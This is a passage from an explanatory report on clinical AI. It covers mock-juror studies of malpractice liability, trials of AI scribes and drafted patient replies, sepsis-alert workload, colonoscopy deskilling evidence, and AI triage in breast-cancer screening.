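It isn't clear that the disclosure should have helped the radiologist so much. If half the tool's flags are false, a flagged scan still has a 50% chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a strong reason for caution. Participants may have taken "50%" to mean that the tool was no better than a coin toss. The figure could help a defence lawyer without showing that the radiologist's decision was reasonable.

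### What a second reading costs

In March 2026 the same group published a follow-up in Nature Health. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, describes the case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and has a brain scan to check for bleeding. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. Doctors then give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

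Of the 142 participants who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI result already available, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Of the other 140, who read that the radiologist had interpreted it twice, first without the AI and then with it, 74 (52.9%) did. Carey points out in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that the second percentage is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment's group without AI.

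The researchers didn't investigate why the second reading helped. The radiologist contradicted the AI in both versions, so Carey's suggestion that participants punished doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI can't be right. Participants may have thought that two looks were more careful than one, or they may have respected an opinion formed independently. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If participants respected the independent opinion, it might be enough for radiologists to record a first impression before the AI result appears.

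The protection takes time, though the experiment didn't measure how much. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls it a trade-off that each practice must weigh for itself. A rough calculation suggests that it isn't worth the time if avoiding lawsuits is the only aim. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad, told Carey that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 scans, or about every seven years. If a second look adds 30 seconds to each scan, that comes to about 833 hours of extra reading per claim. Even if every claim involved a correct AI flag and went before a jury, a 22-point better chance of winning would require about 3,800 hours of extra reading for each additional lawsuit won.

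Most claims involve no such flag, so the true figure would be higher. A better argument for reading first without AI is that it might reduce automation bias, but this still needs testing.

vRad has found a cheaper arrangement. Its AI runs only after the radiologist has signed the report, and software compares the two. If they differ, a second radiologist arbitrates and returns the case to the first, who decides whether to change the report. Only disagreements take up extra time. In a case like the stroke patient's, however, the drug might already be in the patient's arm. Mock jurors haven't judged this arrangement either, and a radiologist who refused to change the report could find a colleague's opinion used in court alongside the AI's.

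### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

The radiologists in these cases always disagreed with the AI or missed the same thing it did. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had earlier studied doctors who follow bad advice in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In March 2020 they asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose, and the patient was always harmed. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

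In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with US and German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They added 248 German physicians because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was negligent.

| Dose given, and the AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
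|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, participants rated doctors' decisions 1.22 points more reasonable when they followed the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave, and 0.68 points more reasonable when the dose was standard. Participants therefore thought it more reasonable to give five times the standard dose on the AI's advice than to give the standard dose against its advice. This is surprising, given the weight that malpractice law has traditionally put on customary practice.

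By 2023, the AI's support raised American participants' ratings of a doctor by only 0.42 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would grow as its use became more common. It seems to have shrunk instead, although the two studies recruited participants through different survey companies. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the overall pattern held.

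The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, but they too gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. So having medical experts make these decisions might not remove the advantage of agreeing with the AI. However, these physicians all worked at academic hospitals and may have had less experience of legal disputes than court-appointed experts.

Nearly all ratings were above the midpoint of 4. Participants saw a doctor with a lower rating as less reasonable, but didn't necessarily think that doctor should lose the case.

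### Blaming the hospital, the developer or the software

When asked in general terms, most people would hold the clinician responsible for an error made with AI. An older survey by Khullar and colleagues found that 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of physicians took this view. Of the public, 32.9% would hold the vendor liable and 22.6% the healthcare organisation. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, respondents blamed the clinician most often for a wrong diagnosis (77.4%), but nearly half also blamed the developer.

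How a hospital uses AI also affects how much blame the hospital receives. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury when AI was involved than when a doctor had acted alone. They varied what the doctor did in a second experiment with 602 people, which Cambridge Judge Business School describes in *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. In one version, the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's output, the usual way of keeping a clinician in the loop. In another, the doctor made an independent assessment and worked the AI's input into it.

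The hospital's average responsibility score was 5.38 when a doctor reviewed the AI's output and 5.59 when the AI acted alone, a difference that could be chance. When the doctor took the more active role, the score fell to 4.87, almost the same as the 4.82 for a doctor working without AI. Hospitals therefore have some reason to want their doctors visibly involved. The scores cover only the hospital, so they don't show whether the doctor got the blame instead.

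In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants read about a hospital that used AI to assess emergency patients with heart attacks. They blamed the developer most when the system discriminated between men and women. A patient's death increased blame for both the developer and the hospital, but more for the hospital.

Some people blame the software itself, which no court can hold liable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault among the victim, an AI system, its user and the company behind it. About 36% of those whose answers passed the study's checks gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that the system couldn't bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

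Three people first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. One of them then moved the system's whole 15% to the company. Another divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the user's to 45% and the victim's to 25%. In 73% of all the answers that had blamed the system, people moved at least part of that blame to the user or the victim, but they moved more than a proportional split would have in only 27%.

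A clinician would correspond to the user in this experiment, so the result fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. However, none of the cases involved a clinician. The closest case involved a man who passed an AI-written diet plan to a friend with kidney disease. Jurors might expect more of a doctor than of a friend, or they might be less willing to blame a doctor.

### How these experiments differ from a trial

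Participants in the radiology experiments read a short text. In the 2026 study they also read a brief account of a radiologist's duty of care, which AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) quotes. They did not receive a judge's full instructions on the law, deliberate with other jurors, or hear opposing experts, who might have disagreed about how visible the bleed was or how far to trust the tool. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that jurors may defer more to an expert who favours AI than to one who doesn't, or the reverse.

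Individual answers also don't translate directly into verdicts. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from a population in which 72.9% sided with the patient, about 92% of them would start with a majority for the patient. If 50% sided with the patient, about 39% would. Discussion might then widen or close that gap. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their size, especially as the radiology results come from one research group.

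The experiments could matter even though most malpractice claims never reach a jury, because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the findings could help hospitals decide whether to settle a case or which workflow to require of their doctors.

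### The pull towards agreement and paperwork

Legal scholars had already suspected that clinicians were safer agreeing with AI. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues this on legal grounds, and the experiments mostly support it. In Penn State's account, Baird says of the radiologist's position, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

Suppose the thyroid tool flags 100 nodules that the endocrinologist considers harmless, and she is right about 98 of them. If she overrides every flag, she spares 98 patients a biopsy but delays treatment for two with cancer. Either of those two might sue, and if jurors reacted as they did in the radiology experiments, about three-quarters would side with the patient. If she follows every flag, she finds both cancers but orders 98 unnecessary biopsies, which are much less likely to lead to lawsuits. Following the flags is therefore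 legally safer for her, but whether it is better for patients depends on how dangerous the cancers and the biopsies are.

The incentive is limited because patients usually sue only after harm. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor who is confident that the advice would injure someone still has good reason to reject it. The experiments also measured only what jurors think. Many clinicians fear being sued, but finding out whether they order more biopsies because of results like these would require a different kind of study.

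A hospital in Shenzhen, China, has put the incentive into its own rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes how the hospital divides responsibility for adverse events involving AI. Developers are responsible for proven design flaws, but a clinician who overrides a correct recommendation "bears liability for any resulting harm". As written, the rule applies even if the override was reasonable at the time, so it is stricter than the ordinary standard of care.

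Clinicians who disagree with an AI tool have a reason to document more. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, so the AI's flag may be on file whatever the clinician writes. The mock-juror results suggest that it would help to record that the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI result, and to have the tool's false-alarm rate available. Such a record could be honest evidence of careful work, but a hurried second look would leave much the same record as a thorough one. Keeping these records also adds to the checking burden on every scan, because nobody knows in advance which one will lead to a lawsuit. None of the radiology experiments tested the simplest precaution, which is to write down a clinical reason for overriding the AI.

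## Measurements of workload and skill where AI is in use

Clinicians have reason to check AI outputs slowly and write down what they did, so that they can catch errors or defend a decision later. Hospitals buy many AI tools to save clinicians time, but whether a tool does so depends on how much checking it adds. Researchers have measured this in working hospitals and clinics, most thoroughly for AI scribes.

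### Minutes and burnout in the scribe trials

Three randomised trials have tested AI scribes in US outpatient clinics. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to usual practice. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report on 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin who received the scribe Abridge in three waves, in random order. Those still waiting served as the comparison group. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 volunteers at Duke University try two scribes in random order.

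In the largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres. Without randomising, they compared changes in working time between the 1,809 clinicians who gained access to an AI scribe and colleagues who didn't.

| Where | Comparison | Time on notes | After-hours work in the record | Burnout |
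|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Scribe or usual practice, randomised | Nabla 9.5% less; DAX no clear change | Not among the main results | Exhaustion scores lower with both, clearly so only for DAX |
| Wisconsin | Scribe or waiting for one, randomised | About 20 minutes less per 8-hour day | About 11 minutes less, which could be chance | About 20% lower |
| Duke | One scribe or the other, randomised | 3 minutes a day less with one than the other | No meaningful difference | Lower than before with both |
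| Five centres | Scribe or none, not randomised | 16 minutes less per 8 scheduled hours | 3 minutes less, which could be chance | Not measured |

(The Wisconsin times leave out a small number of extreme readings. With those included, the saving in after-hours work was 30 minutes, the figure in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026).)

The time savings are small, partly because many clinicians don't use their AI scribe much. UCLA's physicians used theirs in about a third of visits, and only 32% of adopters in the five-centre study used one in at least half of their visits. Those frequent users saved 27 minutes of documentation time per 8 scheduled hours.

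The improvement in how clinicians feel is larger than the time saved would suggest. In Wisconsin, 56.1% of clinicians had high work exhaustion without the scribe and 35.4% with it, although professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, didn't rise significantly. Typing while listening may be tiring in a way that counting minutes doesn't measure. In Singapore, trained observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without (Tan, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*). With the scribe, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation and the total time per patient barely changed, but eye contact with the patient rose from 70% to 77% of the consultation.

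Some of the improvement in survey answers may also reflect enthusiasm, since clinicians in these trials knew whether they had a scribe and many had volunteered because they wanted one. The Duke trial is especially open to this problem because it measured the fall in burnout by comparing the same people before and after. Its random order allows a fair comparison only between the two products.

Before-and-after studies without a comparison group report larger effects and deserve less weight. The best known, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. The novelty of the tool could have affected results over so short a period. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours work fell by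 up to 16.6%, which is the best result, not the average. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis from August 2026, rates the evidence on time savings as low-certainty. Its pooled estimate favours scribes but is consistent with anything from a large time saving to a moderate loss.

### Errors in the notes, and who corrects them

UCLA's physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. The trial recorded one adverse event, which was mild. These reports cover only errors that physicians noticed, so a wrong dose that a physician missed while signing a note would not appear in the survey.

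The Wisconsin team had a language model grade 7,966 notes, so the scores did not depend on what the doctors noticed. The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. The accuracy scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.93, so a fair number of notes must have scored much lower than the average.

Some errors are easy to catch. Dutch cardiologists report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that the stomach drug pantoprazole came out as *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient reported no fun. They also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. That error is more dangerous because it reads like something a doctor might have written.

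Omissions are harder to see. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products for primary care and found omissions in all six. Clinicians also leave things out, probably more often. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes from the same appointments at a hospital clinic. The AI's notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5 against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the pattern is plausible. It changes the clinician's task, because the main risk in writing a short note is leaving something out, while a doctor who signs a long draft also has to find what shouldn't be there. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong,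 2026) found that clinicians using AI scribes spent modestly less time on notes, though the notes were longer.

The clinician who signs an AI-drafted note is expected to correct it, but it's hard to establish how often that happens. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, from a European health system, excluded 138,196 notes from its analysis of editing times because they had no recorded edits. Clinicians may have signed some of those notes unchanged, edited others later in the main record, and discarded the rest. The data couldn't distinguish these cases or show whether the recorded edits corrected mistakes or only adjusted the style.

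A hospital can take on some of the checking. Afshar and Baumann note in their slides that the vendor controls an AI scribe and can change it without notice, so a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Every two weeks, their team therefore tested usage and documentation measures for sudden shifts. These tests might show that notes had become longer or that doctors had begun to spend more time on them, which no single doctor could easily see. They wouldn't correct any individual doctor's notes.

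### Drafted replies to patients

Researchers have measured reading time and writing time separately for messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* used time records to compare replies that clinicians started from a blank page with replies that kept at least a tenth of an AI draft.

| Median seconds per reply | Blank page | Draft partly kept | Draft mostly discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
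| Reading before acting | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| Writing | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total | 157 | 153 | 171 |

(Medians don't add up exactly, and the total also includes time outside the two rows above it.)

When clinicians had a draft they could use, they spent 14 seconds less writing and 19 seconds more reading. Total time did not differ significantly between starting from a blank page and keeping part of a draft. Times were longest when clinicians discarded most of the draft, perhaps because they had read something useless, or because messages the AI answers poorly are also hard for people to answer.

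Other live studies have had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises work by Tai-Seale and colleagues on 10,679 replies from primary care. Access to drafts increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made the replies significantly longer. Physicians tended to keep the AI's pleasantries and rewrite the substance. This explains why they saved no time, and suggests that they were reading the drafts properly, unlike many doctors in the MedStar simulation, who sent dangerous drafts unchanged.

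*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies and nearly always edited those they did use. Measured time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt less burdened, perhaps because editing a draft is easier than starting from nothing. Making the work less unpleasant has some value even if it takes just as long. But a manager who gives staff more messages to answer because they feel less burdened would be assuming a time saving that the pilots did not consistently show.

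### A clinic day in minutes

The published figures give a rough account of one day with eight hours of scheduled patient time and 20 replies to messages. The figures for notes come from the five US centres, and those for replies come from the table above.

| One clinic day | Minutes saved | Minutes added |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing notes | 16.0 | |
| Other work in the record | | 2.6 |
| Writing 20 replies | 4.7 | |
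| Reading before 20 replies | | 6.3 |
| Total | 20.7 | 8.9 |

The clinician gains about 12 minutes, or about 15 if we use the median total times for replies instead of adding up their parts. Documentation time fell by 2.6 minutes more than total time in the record, which fell by 13.4 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may spend some of the time they save reviewing notes for accuracy, answering messages or following up test results, but they didn't measure this. Counting all 2.6 minutes as checking is therefore pessimistic.

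In another way the account is optimistic, because documentation time includes only the editing that clinicians actually do in the note, which may be less than they should do. For a doctor who sees 16 patients, a saving of 12 minutes comes to 45 seconds per patient. If checking each note properly took another 45 seconds, the doctor would save nothing, and 45 seconds isn't much extra reading when the notes are longer.

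The average combines groups of clinicians with very different time savings. Primary care clinicians with a scribe spent 25 minutes less in the record per eight scheduled hours, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants spent 39 minutes less. Surgical specialists saved about 3 minutes, which could easily be due to chance.

### Who gets the saved time

Some of the time that AI scribes save goes to seeing more patients. Clinicians in the five-centre study had about half a visit more per week after they gained access to a scribe. Adopters had been seeing about 28 patients a week. At half an hour each, that is roughly 14 scheduled hours, in which a scribe would save about 24 minutes. The extra half visit would take about 15 of those minutes, and the proportion is the same whatever the length of an appointment. The estimate of extra visits is imprecise, so the time they take could be as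 low as 5 minutes or as high as the whole saving.

None of the five centres required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues think the extra visits may have filled open slots or unscheduled time. If so, many of the clinicians may have chosen to see these patients. The study doesn't show what would happen if a hospital shortened appointments because it had bought scribes. But it does show that clinicians have little room for more visits, because one extra half-hour visit a day would take twice the average time saved.

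After-hours work is the best measure of whether clinicians get time back for themselves, and it hardly changed. Duke found no meaningful difference between its two scribes, and the reductions in Wisconsin and at the five centres could be due to chance. In the five-centre study, however, women did 6 minutes less after-hours work per eight scheduled hours, while men had no reduction.

The financial effects of AI scribes are easier to trace. At the five centres, the scribes brought in an estimated $167 more per clinician per month from visits, before subtracting the cost of the scribe. In Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, usually people who write up notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35 as the health system expanded its AI scribe, and costs fell by $4.4 million. Doctors who used to have a human scribe may not be writing any less with the AI tool, because they already had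 drafts to check and now check ones written by software.

### Sepsis alerts

An alert creates a new task for clinicians, whereas a scribe takes over one they already had to do. Epic, which supplies many hospitals' electronic records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers found that it performed poorly. Epic replaced it in 2022 with a version that each hospital can tune on its own patients. By August 2025 the new version was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

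In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The new version is clearly better, but at least 74% of the patients it flags do not develop sepsis, and it misses 40% of sepsis cases.

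The number of alerts varied a lot between hospitals. Based on calculations from the study's figures, the model would flag about 190 of every 1,000 patients at the University of Michigan and about 50 of every 1,000 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The alert threshold had to be set at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare to catch the same share of cases. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most of its sepsis cases.

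The number of flagged patients understates the workload, because the model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. When every alert is counted, staff would have to deal with or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for every true one at another threshold, a level it describes as probably unsustainable in routine care. Hospitals can reduce interruptions by suppressing repeat alerts for, say, eight hours, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

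Nurses often do the work of responding to alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend that true alerts be separated from false ones through team huddles or bedside screening, which is also done by nurses. They didn't measure how long this takes. If a bedside check takes five minutes and nurses check each flagged patient once, they will spend between 20 and 40 minutes for each patient who turns out to have sepsis. If they respond to every alert, they will spend between 1 hour 45 minutes and almost 3 hours for each case that begins within 12 hours.

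Even three hours may be worthwhile if it saves a life. For the cases it caught, the model typically reached its threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, depending on the hospital. But the study wasn't designed to test whether earlier warnings reduced deaths. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 review, notes that the benefit of one well-studied warning system seems to depend heavily on clinicians confirming the alert and acting in time. Yet studies don't consistently address who receives alerts or whether the load is manageable. The August 2026 meta-analysis found a single study in which workload rose after a hospital introduced sepsis alerts, and it rates the certainty of the evidence on such tools as very low. How much work the alerts create for nurses is therefore largely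 unknown, although the number of alerts is well documented.

### Detection rates after the AI is switched off

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through reliance on a tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. Adenomas are a common type of precancerous growth, and the usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

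In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

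The study used existing records and had no comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result an early signal, because seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients could also explain it. The mix is a particular worry because, once a centre has AI, somebody decides which patients to examine without it, and those patients may be less likely to have adenomas. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for recorded differences, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though perhaps long enough for them to get used to waiting for the software to point something out.

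A separate Norwegian trial, which began in 2021, didn't find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a study planned in advance, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is related to the adenoma rate but not the same measure.

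| Colonoscopies that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. The 36.3% afterwards is not good evidence of a lasting gain, because the doctors with the higher rates did most of the colonoscopies in that phase. Once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, their results without the AI were about the same as before, with no clear sign that they had learned from the tool or lost skill by using it. The experienced doctors' results didn't change significantly at any stage.

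This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The phases were not run in random order, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last one. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall to roughly 23% to a rise to roughly 31%. They also gained nothing measurable from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Removing a tool that doctors rely on more could do more harm. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it for a year or more, then test both groups without AI.

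Much less is known about skills other than finding polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Doctors in training learn partly by writing notes, because they have to decide what mattered in a consultation and what to do about it, and scribes take over some of that writing. The 37 residents who adopted scribes in the five-centre study saved 94 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, far more than fully trained doctors did. Rotenstein and colleagues say the effect on the residents' learning is unknown.

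### How lost skill weakens oversight

Losing unaided skill matters mainly because a clinician in the loop is there to handle the cases in which the AI fails. When a colonoscopy system marks a harmless fold, the doctor has to recognise it as harmless, and when the system misses a polyp, only the doctor's own searching can find it. Both tasks use the ability that reliance on the AI may erode.

In the invented example of 1,000 outputs, the clinician caught 18 of 30 errors and let 12 through. If their ability to catch errors fell by 21%, the relative fall in the Polish adenoma detection rate, they would catch about 14 and let 16 through. A third more errors would reach patients, with the same tool and checking time. This assumes that finding adenomas and catching AI errors decline together, which nobody has tested.

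A hospital might not notice that its doctors have lost skill, because while the AI is running it finds most of what they would now miss, and the combined results can look as good as before or better. The loss shows only when the system goes down, when a doctor moves to a clinic without one, or when an update makes the tool worse and the person meant to notice has come to depend on it. The crew of Flight 447 faced the first of these situations when their autopilot disconnected. To detect the loss earlier, a hospital would have to keep measuring what its clinicians can do without AI, as the Polish and Norwegian researchers did, which means some patients would have their colonoscopies without it.

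## Trials of AI that reduces what clinicians must review

In the invented example of 1,000 outputs, checking only the riskiest saved most of the work but missed a few more errors. Researchers have tried selective review on real patients, most thoroughly in breast screening, where radiologists spend most of their time on normal scans.

### One reader or two in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI to select the mammograms that needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to two readers without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

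The AI system, Transpara, gave each scan in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read the rest, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were supposed to finish reading the scan before turning on the marks that showed where the AI had found something suspicious. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

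| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the AI and found 76 more cancers. They did about 181 readings per cancer found, compared with 419 without the AI.

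The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's news report, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers set out to show only that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and they narrowly did so.

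Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer in the next two years. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that a later screening would have found, and some may never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and the AI group did not have more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should make it clearer how many of the additional cancers were harmless.

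Radiologists still decided whether to recall each woman. The AI marked 655 scans as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling the whole group would have brought back about 400 more women. Most of them probably did not have cancer, but the radiologists may have dismissed some who did.

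### Normal tags and late alerts in Germany

A larger study in Germany kept both readers but changed how they divided their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The AI system, made by Vara, tagged 57% of the scans as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these scans without help, and the AI raised an alert only if the radiologist was about to report one as normal. The radiologist then looked at the marked area and accepted or rejected the suggestion.

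Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, alerts appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077 of these, and doctors then diagnosed 204 cancers. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, a much higher yield than the sepsis alerts had.

The comparison with ordinary screening is weaker than MASAI's, because radiologists chose which scans to read with the AI. Some used it for the scans tagged normal and switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it. Before the correction, detection was 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group had more recalls (44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000). After the correction, detection was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were about equal. The size of the detection gap and the finding on recalls therefore depend heavily on the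 correction, although the researchers tested it in several ways and got similar results.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled than in ordinary screening. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in ordinary screening, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. But radiologists had found 20 cancers among the scans tagged normal in the AI group, and those women would have received a normal result.

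### Scans that no radiologist reads

AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, did leave scans unread. According to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, radiologists were to read only scans that scored above 7 on Transpara. In Sweden, a score of 7 or below counted as low risk, but one radiologist still read the scan.

*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (AuntMinnie) reports that radiologists in Córdoba read about a third of all the scans. According to the study's abstract, published by cancer.fr (2026), workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, too much for the researchers to conclude that the AI strategy was no worse on that measure. Detection and recalls rose with ordinary two-dimensional mammograms but stayed stable with three-dimensional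 imaging. Each recall requires more tests and staff time, so the fall in scans read overstates how much work the AI saved.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* discusses studies that added AI to two human readers, so that it could flag scans for discussion even when both readers had judged them normal. This may find more cancers, but it doesn't reduce the number of scans radiologists must read.

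### A traffic light in Kenyan clinics

In Kenya, AI has checked clinicians' work. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. Whenever a clinician finishes part of a patient's record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, reviews it in the background. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore, but the clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing.

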